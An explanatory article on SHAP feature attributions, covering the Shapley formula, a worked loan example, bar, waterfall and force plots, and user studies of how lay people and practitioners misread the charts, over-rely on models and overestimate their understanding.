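# How people read and use SHAP feature attributions when making decisions

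## What SHAP values are, how they are shown, and what the experiments measure

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single predictions of machine-learning models by splitting each one into contributions from the model's inputs. A loan officer looking at a 60% risk of default can see how much of that figure comes from the applicant's income and how much from missed payments. These contributions often appear as a bar chart next to the score. In fraud detection, credit and healthcare, the model's output is rarely the final decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, describes the chart's intended reader, a person who reviews each prediction with limited time and attention.

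SHAP values are based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to machine learning in 2010 and 2014. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, the approach was widely adopted only after Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). We can't tell from the mathematics whether SHAP charts help people make better decisions, so researchers have studied this by showing the charts to lay people, fraud analysts, doctors and job counsellors.

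### The question a SHAP value answers

A feature is one input to a model, such as income or blood pressure. The model takes a person's value for each feature and returns a prediction, such as a price or a probability. A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction. A SHAP value is a feature attribution computed with the Shapley formula.

SHAP values measure how much each feature contributes relative to a base value, the model's average prediction. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, against an average prediction of €310,000. The nearby park contributes +€30,000, the area of 50 square metres +€10,000, the second floor nothing, and the ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average, not to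 the €300,000 itself.

The base value plus all the SHAP values always equals the prediction. This property is called additivity, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms. They also require that a feature missing from the case gets an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution does not shrink if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are. They proved that the only additive method that meets all three requirements is the one that uses Shapley's formula. This is a strong reason to prefer SHAP as a description of the model, but it is not evidence of how readers will interpret the numbers.

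### The formula

For a feature $i$, the SHAP value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is therefore the change in the average prediction when feature $i$ is known in addition to those in $S$.

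The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. (The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, the number of ways to arrange three things.) *Shapley Values* describes the features as entering a room in random order, each changing the prediction as it enters. A feature's SHAP value is the average change when it enters, over all possible orders.

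The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so a model with 12 features has 4,096 groups. Software usually avoids evaluating every group by sampling some or using shortcuts for particular types of model.

### A loan with two features

Take a model that predicts default from two features only. With neither feature known, it predicts a 20% risk. With the applicant's low income known, the prediction is 30%. With the missed payments known and the income unknown, it is 35%. With both known it is 60%. Two features can arrive in two orders:

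| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 points (20% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Missed payments first | 25 points (35% to 60%) | 15 points (20% to 35%) |
| Average: the SHAP value | 17.5 points | 22.5 points |

The base value is 20%, the two SHAP values add up to 40 points, and 20 plus 40 gives the prediction of 60%.

The 17.5 points for income are the average of the 10 points it adds in one order and the 25 it adds in the other. A loan officer who reads the payment history before the income is following the order in the second row of the table, where income adds 25 points.

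The averaging also hides interactions between features. Low income alone adds 10 points and missed payments alone add 15, but together they add 40, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 15 points come only from the combination, and the formula splits them equally, 7.5 to each feature. A model in which low income always adds 17.5 points and missed payments always add 22.5 would give this applicant the same SHAP values, so a reader could not tell from the chart which of the two models produced it.

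### What "not known" means

Most models can't make a prediction if a value such as income is missing. To treat a feature as unknown, the software fills it in with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. In the apartment example, *Shapley Values* replaces the apartment's floor with that of another apartment chosen at random, then repeats this with further apartments. The 35% in the loan example is likewise an average, over predictions that combine this applicant's missed payments with many other people's incomes. The several versions of the Shapley calculation differ in how they choose the substitute values.

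The choice of comparison group also affects the explanation. The same chapter explains a model's prediction of one penguin's sex twice, first comparing the bird with penguins of all species and then with its own species only. In the second comparison, the bird's body weight becomes the reason for its low predicted probability of being female. Neither explanation is wrong, because each compares the bird with a different group.

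So we can't use either 17.5 or 25 to predict what would happen if the applicant earned more. Suppose half of the other applicants have the same low income, and the other half have a high income at which the model predicts a 10% risk even with missed payments. The average of 60% and 10% is 35%, as in the example. Raising this applicant's income to the high level would then lower the prediction by 50 points. A smaller raise might lower it by 5 points or not at all. A positive SHAP value also doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

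A feature's effect on a model's prediction can also differ from its effect on the real outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true causes. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs had a higher predicted chance of renewing. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal less likely. Heavy users who needed the product reported more bugs and also renewed more often. Discounts slightly raised the chance of renewal, but SHAP showed a negative relationship because the sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who needed the product least. The model predicted renewals well, but a manager who read its SHAP values as advice would have cut discounts and might have concluded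 that bugs help renewal.

Some of the experiments compare SHAP with explanations that come closer to showing how changing the inputs would change the prediction. LIME generates artificial cases near the one at hand, gets the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients approximate how the prediction responds to small changes in each feature. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the prediction, for example that the model would have predicted a low risk had the applicant missed no payments. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, use "actionability" to mean that a small change in an important feature will move the model's score. LIME's coefficients can be read this way, but SHAP values cannot always be.

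### Three ways to draw the same numbers

The simplest way to show SHAP values is a bar chart. The loan applicant's chart has two bars that start at a zero line, one of 22.5 for missed payments and one of 17.5 for income. Both extend to the right because both features raise the predicted risk. A feature that lowered the risk would have a bar to the left. The bars don't show the base value of 20% or the prediction of 60%, so an interface has to print the prediction separately.

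SHAP's *bar plot* documentation also covers a global version of this single-case chart, which looks much the same. Each bar in the global version shows the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many cases, ignoring their sign. A long bar for income means that income generally has a large effect on the model's predictions, but it doesn't show whether income raised or lowered the prediction for a particular applicant.

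A waterfall plot puts the bars end to end, so the reader can see how the SHAP values add up instead of having to work it out from a bar chart. SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation explains that the plot is read from the bottom up, starting at the base value. Red bars raise the prediction and blue bars lower it. For the loan, the income bar at the bottom runs from 20% to 37.5%, and the missed-payments bar above it runs from 37.5% to 60%.

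The halfway point of 37.5% is the base value plus income's average contribution, and the model never predicts it at any stage of the example. It could be mistaken for the prediction once income is known, which is 30%. The SHAP software sorts the rows by size, with the largest at the top, so their order doesn't show the order in which features became known.

A force plot shows all the feature attributions on one horizontal line. For the loan, two red segments, 17.5 and 22.5 points long, cover the range from 20% to 60% and point right, toward the prediction. Any blue segments would lie to the right of the 60% mark and point left. Collaris and colleagues point out that this places the features that raise the prediction on the left, while a bar chart places them on the right. They also note that using red for positive and blue for negative reverses a common colour convention.

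The waterfall and force plots show more information than the bar chart, but readers have to learn more rules to understand them. All three often show only the features with the largest attributions.

The units can also confuse readers. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular type of model, the SHAP software by default explains log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, a 20% risk is about −1.39 and a 60% risk is about 0.41. Few loan officers would recognise either number as a risk, so study designers have to decide whether to convert them before showing the chart.

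### What the experiments measure

Comprehension is whether people can read the explanation correctly, and researchers test it with a quiz that has right and wrong answers. Collaris and colleagues asked whether a feature was among the top three contributors to a house price, whether its effect was positive or negative, and what the combined effect of two features was. For the loan chart, the answer to that last kind of question would be 40 points. They counted correct answers and timed the responses.

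People's ratings of an explanation are a separate outcome. For instance, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had analysts mark each explanation as confusing or clear. Someone can find the waterfall plot clear and still wrongly believe that 37.5% was the prediction with income known.

Trust, as used here, is also self-reported. It is people's stated willingness to depend on the model, usually measured with rating scales. Reliance is how far their decisions actually follow the model. The two can differ, since an analyst may call the model untrustworthy but follow it anyway for lack of anything better, or praise it and then overrule it on every difficult case. More reliance is not automatically good, because people may over-rely on the model by following it when it is wrong. To detect over-reliance, an experiment needs cases where the researchers know the model erred.

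For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can measure reliance by counting how often the final decision agrees with the model, or how often people switch to the model's answer after seeing it. For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice. *Advice taking* research commonly uses a set-up that *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes: a person makes a first estimate, receives an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

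$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If someone first values a house at €200,000, sees the model's estimate of €260,000, and settles on €230,000, the weight of advice is 30,000 divided by 60,000, or 0.5. A person who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1. If the first estimate equals the model's, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

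A person who gives the model a weight of 0.5 may end up with a better or worse estimate. If the house sells for €250,000, moving toward the model cuts the error from €50,000 to €20,000, but if it sells for €210,000, the same move doubles the error from €10,000 to €20,000. Studies therefore also need to measure accuracy, which is the share of correct decisions or, for numerical estimates, the distance from the true value.

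Decision confidence is how sure people say they are of their own decision. In the fraud and risk reviews of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, analysts rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Higher confidence is welcome if the decisions have also improved, but otherwise the explanation has made people surer of the same mistakes and perhaps less inclined to ask a colleague for a second look. Time per case is also hard to interpret on its own, because a faster decision may mean that the chart saved work or that the reviewer stopped checking.

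### Why the comparison has to be with the score alone

Suppose that reviewers decide correctly in 65% of cases when they work alone, and in 75% when they see the model's prediction and a SHAP chart. If another group that sees only the prediction also reaches 75%, then the whole 10-point gain comes from the prediction and the chart adds nothing.

That second group is in the score-only condition, where people see the model's prediction but no explanation. This condition matters because when a model is more accurate than its users, following it more often will improve their decisions, with or without an explanation. Comparing people who work alone with people who see a score and a chart mixes the effect of the score with the effect of the chart. Only comparing the score-only condition with the same score plus a chart isolates the effect of the explanation, provided that the cases are comparable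 and participants are randomly assigned to conditions.

Average accuracy can stay the same while over-reliance, meaning following the model when it is wrong, rises. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who sees only the model's score follows the model on 70 of the 80 correct predictions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and so makes 70 + 5 = 75 correct decisions. With a SHAP chart, the reviewer follows it on 74 of the correct predictions and 19 of the wrong ones, which gives 74 + 1 = 75. Over-reliance has risen from 15 cases in 20 to 19 in 20, but a study that reported only accuracy would not show this increase.

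Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had each participant review cases under different conditions in a randomised order, including a control without any explanation. They estimated the effects on accuracy, confidence and time relative to that control, adjusting for factors such as case difficulty and the analyst's experience. Participants could not rate the clarity of an explanation in the control, so the researchers compared each version's clarity with the average instead. Comprehension quizzes about charts cannot use a no-explanation control either. Collaris and colleagues used the bar chart as their baseline, so their study can test whether a waterfall or force plot is easier to read than a bar chart, but not whether people decide better with any of these charts than with the predicted price alone.

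## Whether people read the charts correctly: a quiz about house prices

Collaris and colleagues tested whether readers benefit from the extra information in waterfall and force plots. They trained a model on 1970s census data to predict house prices around Boston from 12 features, including the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. They then drew charts of its predictions for two houses.

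The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree. In the first experiment, 267 people passed the attention checks. Each saw two of the three chart types, one for each house, and answered the same kinds of questions about both. The researchers varied which chart came first to separate the effect of the chart from the effect of practice.

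### Nine questions per chart

Two of the nine questions were about ranking, such as which feature contributed most to the predicted price. Four were about direction, such as whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted price. The other three were about additivity. One asked for the combined effect of two features, and two asked for a set of features that would put the price above a given amount.

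The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a correct answer. For a participant of average ability, its coefficients correspond to roughly these chances:

| Chart | Ranking | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Most people could pick out the longest bar, whichever chart they had. Scores in the other two columns are much lower, partly because several questions asked people to select every correct option, which is harder to get right by luck than a choice among four.

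People did worse on ranking and additivity questions with a force plot, mainly if it was the first chart they saw. The gap had largely gone among those who saw it second, perhaps because the bar chart or waterfall plot they had just worked through taught them what to look for. Ranking questions also took longer with a force plot, and participants rated it as less informative than the bar chart.

The waterfall plot results are more surprising, because this chart should be the most likely to help with additivity. On the first house, Collaris and colleagues found no significant difference between waterfall plots and bar charts for any type of question. On the second house, people did slightly better with waterfall plots on questions about direction and additivity, which the researchers interpreted as a small learning effect. They suggest that the effort of reading a more complicated chart cancels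 out the benefit of the extra information. It's also possible that people didn't need the help, since they could read two bars and add the values themselves.

One additivity question was especially hard. Participants had to find a minimal set of features that, "if considered by the model", would put the price above a certain amount. Many seem to have missed the word "minimal", and 52% would have been right without that requirement. The wording is also misleading, because the only way to answer from the chart is to add SHAP values to the base value, and the total, like the 37.5% in the loan example, is not what the model would predict from those features alone. So the question tests whether people can add up the bars, but the expected answer relies on a slightly wrong interpretation of the total.

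### Redesigned charts and different readers

Some of the difficulty could have come from odd design choices in the SHAP software. In a second experiment with 279 new participants, the researchers made the waterfall plot read from top to bottom, moved the positive contributions in the force plot to the right, and changed nothing else.

The new designs didn't clearly help. People in the second experiment did a little worse on ranking questions and a little better on direction questions relative to ranking. The force plot no longer seemed to work much worse than the other charts, but the evidence for an improvement was weak. Ranking scores dropped for all the charts, including the bar chart, which hadn't changed. This suggests that the two groups of participants differed somewhat, so small differences between the experiments are hard to attribute to the redesign.

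Collaris and colleagues had also expected experienced readers to benefit more from the complex charts. They used questionnaires to measure familiarity with graphs, "cognitive skills" and knowledge of AI. Among the 546 people in the two experiments combined, none of the three made much difference to which chart worked best. People who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. Those with high cognitive scores did somewhat better on additivity with bar charts, but not with waterfall plots.

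The researchers conclude that their advice to use bar charts applies to all users, whatever their skills. That seems too strong, because participants rated themselves and all had a degree. The cognitive questions also included statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", which measures enjoyment of thinking more than ability. A test of actual graph-reading skill in a more mixed group might find larger differences.

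The quiz also covered only one prediction task, and its charts were fairly easy to interpret because SHAP values for a house price are in dollars rather than log-odds. The researchers expect similar results for models that sort cases into categories, but they didn't test any. Nobody in either experiment had to value or buy a house, so quiz scores may not show how well people would judge an estimate. Someone who can't add two bars might still notice that a price looks wrong for the neighbourhood, and someone with full marks might accept a bad estimate.

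### What happens if a feature increases

The most serious misreading was on one of the direction questions, which asked whether the predicted price would rise, fall or stay the same if a particular feature increased. Participants could also answer "You cannot tell", which was correct, but 91% said the price would rise or fall.

Readers can't tell from a SHAP value what the model would predict at a higher value of the feature, as with the applicant's income in the loan example. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built an experiment around this problem in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, using furniture instead of houses. They generated prices from an item's height and length with formulas that had turning points. As length increased, the price of some items rose and then fell, while the price of others fell and then rose.

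Suppose the turning point is a length of 12, and lengths are spread evenly between 7 and 17. The formula lowers the price by the square of the item's distance from 12, in dollars. Items of length 11 and 13 each lose $1. The average item loses about $8.30, so length has a SHAP value of about +$7.30 for both items. If each item were one unit longer, the first item's price would rise by $1 and the second's would fall by $3. The correct answers are therefore opposite, even though the SHAP values are the same.

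Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, and split them into four groups of 20. Everyone saw an item's measurements and price and had to say whether increasing its length would increase its price. Three groups also saw an importance score for each measurement, which came from SHAP, LIME, or a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM makes predictions by adding up a separate curve for each feature. Participants practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

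| Information shown | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| LIME scores | 69.4% |
| No scores | 48.6% |
| GAM scores | 45.7% |
| SHAP scores | 41.4% |

People shown SHAP scores did no better than people shown no scores. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP made people's answers worse. LIME scores did help, because they approximate how the price responds to a small change, which is what the question was about. Even so, not everyone in the LIME group worked out how to use them.

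More practice probably wouldn't have helped the SHAP group much, because the SHAP scores contained very little information they could use. The researchers also trained a computer program on the same task. After 1,000 practice items, it got 99.7% right with LIME scores, but only 64.9% with SHAP scores and 60.3% with neither.

### How the instructions made it worse

The instructions can encourage the misreading too. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score means the measurement's value "contributes to the furniture item having a high price". This is a reasonable description of a SHAP value, but many participants took it to mean that a positive score for length implies a higher price for a longer item. Several reported using a strategy from the instructions, although the instructions contained none, and they stuck with it instead of learning from the feedback.

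After reading participants' descriptions of their strategies, the researchers shortened the explanation for the main experiment. The new version described the score only as a measurement's contribution to that item's price, and added that scores differ between items. The researchers did not compare the two wordings experimentally, so we don't know how much the change helped. The pilot is still a useful warning for anyone writing a caption, because the sentence that caused the trouble was accurate.

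Collaris and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered from common sense about the world, which would explain the 91%. A participant who assumes that house prices fall when crime rises can answer without looking at the chart. That participant would be confusing the real causes of house prices with how the model calculates its predictions.

This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, and the 91% includes everyone who expected a change in either direction. In the furniture pilot, the instructions asked people to set aside anything they knew about furniture prices, but many still took a positive score for length to mean that a longer piece would cost more. So common sense probably doesn't fully explain the errors. Some people seem to read the sign of the score as the direction in which the prediction will move. People taking a quiz may also be reluctant to choose "You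 cannot tell" because it feels like giving up.

The same mistake turns up with simpler importance charts. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people several kinds of explanation for a model that predicts disease risk. One was a bar chart of how important each of seven health measures was to the model overall. It didn't use SHAP values, and it had no positive or negative bars. One statement participants had to judge was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The correct response was that the chart doesn't provide this information.

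Xuan and colleagues found that people understood what the bar chart showed better than they understood counterfactual explanations or a display of the model's structure. But they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the bar chart, and those who did tended to be overconfident.

People can also take the chart as advice. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, one participant saw that body weight was more important than exercise to a health prediction and decided to concentrate on diet instead of going to the gym. But exercise may be how a person loses weight, which a model's importance scores don't show. *EUCA* recommends that designers warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome.

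### Clearer charts of an unfair model

People who read a chart correctly may not like what it shows. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied charts of a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to give people loans. The model was badly biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

In the first part of the study, 438 people, mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning, looked at seven loan cases. Each person saw one of six types of chart: a SHAP waterfall plot, a SHAP force plot, a LIME bar chart, a coloured table of contributions from the software package ELI5, a ceteris-paribus profile, or an Anchors rule. A ceteris-paribus profile is a curve showing how the prediction changes as one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. Anchors gives an if-then rule that is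 nearly always enough to produce the same prediction. The researchers used the same contribution values and feature order wherever they could, so the study mainly compares ways of drawing them.

Participants answered questions about the model's decision, the most important feature, and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. They also rated their trust in the model and said whether they thought it was unfair. Higher numbers in this table mean more correct answers, more perceived bias and more trust:

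| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The force plot scored only one point below the waterfall plot on comprehension. The gap was smaller than in the house-price quiz, perhaps because this survey used 5 features instead of 12 and began with a tutorial. When asked what had helped them understand the model, 16 participants named the base value as most helpful and 52 named it as least helpful. This is consistent with the house-price quiz, where the waterfall plot did no better than the bar chart.

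The low score for ceteris-paribus profiles needs careful interpretation because the quiz asked about the size and direction of contributions, which people have to work out for themselves from the curves. Kaufman and colleagues didn't ask what would happen to the prediction if one feature increased, which a ceteris-paribus profile shows directly and which nearly everyone got wrong with SHAP.

People who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers attributed this to perceived bias. Each point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

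A good explanation of a bad model should have this effect, because a person who sees that the model marks applicants down for being women has a reason not to rely on it. It would have been worrying if trust had risen with comprehension here.

A correlation can't show that the charts caused the change, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments with 380 new participants. In the first, they added explicit contribution values to the ceteris-paribus profiles. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26.

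In the second, everyone saw the same kind of clear chart, but half saw it for the biased model and half for one trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Trust was 0.44 higher for the fairer model, even though it was slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%). So clear charts don't lower trust in every model. Some participants still considered the fairer model discriminatory, apparently because its inputs included sex and age.

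In the third experiment, the researchers kept the biased model and changed only the chart. One version was as simple as possible, and the other added ceteris-paribus curves that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature. With the more complicated version, perceived bias was 0.27 lower and trust was 0.20 higher, while comprehension hardly changed. A company could use this to make an unfair model look more trustworthy without changing its predictions or putting anything false in the chart.

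Participants' trust was also 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought the model would give them a loan, or would rightly refuse them one, than when they believed neither. This difference is much larger than any effect of changing the chart, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so trusting the model could partly have led people to hold them. All of these results are ratings of trust, and no participant had to approve or refuse a loan with the model's help, so we don't know whether the people who noticed the bias would have overruled the model.

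## Whether people understand as much as they think: a lending study

A loan officer who sees explanations for one applicant after another will probably form a view of how the model works in general. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied whether people overestimate how good that view is.

The lending study started from the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias that Rozenblit and Keil described and named in 2002. People tend to think they understand how something complicated works until they have to explain it, and then they lower their rating of their own understanding. Researchers have found this with bicycles, crossbows and tides. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, perhaps because it's easier to tell whether you know a country's capital than whether you know how a crossbow works.

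SHAP values could encourage the illusion because they turn a complicated model into a few numbers. Someone who has seen the SHAP values for several applicants may feel able to predict the model's output for the next one. But the same feature value can have different SHAP values for different applicants. In the two-feature loan example, a low income contributes 17.5 points for an applicant with missed payments. If a fifth of applicants at every income level have missed payments, the same low income contributes only about 8 points for an applicant who has missed none.

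### Five ratings of the same understanding

Participants played the role of private lenders on a website where people lend money to each other. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table, with a model's predicted risk of default for each. The model used seven features, including credit history, number of dependants and self-employment.

Chromik and colleagues showed the SHAP values as colours in the table. A red cell raised the predicted risk above the base value of 32%, a blue cell lowered it, and a stronger colour meant a larger SHAP value. Pointing at a cell showed its SHAP value. For instance, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load other requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction. They could therefore test what happens when a feature changes, which nobody could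 do in the house-price quiz.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did the study online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 1 meant knowing which features the model had and what it predicted, a 4 meant also knowing which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing how much each value mattered and how the features interacted. They gave a new rating after each stage:

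| Stage just completed | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the table with SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions described an applicant and asked which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into, such as 0–20%. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing at random would get 1.9 questions right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned only a little about the model.

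After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave a rating at least a point lower than the one they gave after exploring the table. In the moderated group, much of the drop came after the writing task, as in the original research on the illusion. The online group's average barely changed until they saw their results. They had spent 3.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. They were also more confident in their answers, although they did slightly worse.

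The fall after the writing task is better evidence for the illusion than the later fall, because nobody had yet told participants how well they were doing. The later fall is partly a reaction to a bad score on a hard test. Someone who chose a 4 was only claiming to know which features matter most, which isn't enough to tell whether the model will predict a risk of 29% or 45%.

The study also can't show that SHAP values cause the illusion. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation. Their rating rose by only 0.42 after they saw the SHAP values, and some of that rise could have come from spending more time with the data. Nobody took the test without having seen SHAP values, so we don't know whether the explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour.

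### From a few applicants to a general rule

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored the table. They mostly looked for patterns in the colours, then for cases that didn't fit. One concluded that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, but soon found an exception after loading more applicants. Participants often copied an applicant into the simulator and changed one value at a time, which is a sensible way to learn about a model.

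Participants had more trouble deciding how far a finding applied. For example, one wrong generalisation was that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. This rule used two features and left out another, such as gender, that also affected the prediction. A lender who remembered the rule could expect a high risk score for an applicant the model rates as fairly safe.

Some participants also assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, for example that if one dependant lowers the risk, two must lower it further. When they found a case that didn't fit, they called the model illogical. All six noticed that features interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much this mattered. The SHAP values were correct for the applicants they had seen, but participants made mistakes when they applied them to other applicants.

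### Whether expertise protects people

Most of these participants had no practical knowledge of AI. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP charts and six used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM).

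The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user checked the age pattern with a separate statistical test and concluded "All's good!" when the results matched, but they matched because the test and the chart used the same faulty data.

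Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, again using SHAP or GAM charts. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured in a chart explaining a single prediction, and another 16.4% were partly right. Over half didn't understand the axis at all. Many who misunderstood the charts thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

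About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model about as ready for use as the others did.

People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and to be more cautious about deploying the model. But one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months questioned the jump in the late thirties. People who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them better (a correlation of 0.49).

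A later experiment gives less reason to rely on expertise. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. Of these participants, 25 had SHAP charts, 25 had no explanation tool and had to find or write their own code, and the rest had GAM charts or one of two interactive tools.

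The SHAP group spent an average of 4.6 minutes on the questions and got 42% right. The group without a tool spent 19.7 minutes and got 59% right. People using the other tools got 41% to 44% right, and the interactive tools also took more mental effort. In an exploratory analysis, prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools didn't prevent the problem. The researchers think that people with charts settled for the first answer that looked good enough, while those without charts had to work with the data.

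This is plausible, but the questions were designed to catch that kind of reading. Each one included a wrong answer that would look obviously right to someone glancing at the charts, and people without the charts were less likely to choose it. The gap might be smaller with ordinary questions. Both studies also tested expertise in machine learning, which is different from a loan officer's or a doctor's knowledge of the cases.

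Xuan and colleagues' study of disease-risk explanations helps explain the overconfidence. People were too confident only about what they read into an explanation, and their confidence about what it showed was about right.

The bar chart in that study didn't use SHAP values, but the same thing could easily happen with a SHAP chart. A loan officer may be right that missed payments have the longest bar, but wrong, and just as sure, that low income would add as many points for the next applicant as it did for this one. Confidence in a decision, which researchers have measured in fraud analysts, could behave differently from this confidence about the explanation.

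### How much attention explanations get

People in these studies had a reason to examine the explanations because they had to answer questions about the model. Someone who just wants to decide a case may hardly look at them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found this problem by accident in an online experiment on trust.

Participants saw the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text. The bar charts and texts used SHAP values. The highlighting came from an earlier round of the experiment, in which the researchers chose the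 AI's suggestions themselves and calculated importance scores to match.

The analysis covered 283 people. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before making their final choice, although this figure may include people who had no explanation to read. People spent about 3.2 times as long on bar charts as on the suggestion alone, and about 4 times as long on texts. Across all the versions, they took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

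The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it. This is weaker evidence of careless reading than it seems. The instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read further. Some may also have read it and preferred to give the right answer.

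People were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds, compared with 66.8% when they took over 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that reading an explanation lowers accuracy. But because the quick choices were more often right, Spillner and colleagues couldn't simply treat the fast participants as careless and remove them.

Explanations that people spent longer on were also more persuasive. When the AI's answer differed from someone's first choice, the odds that they would switch to it were about 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with a text explanation. These estimates are very uncertain, and the people without explanations had taken part in the earlier round, so they aren't an ideal comparison group.

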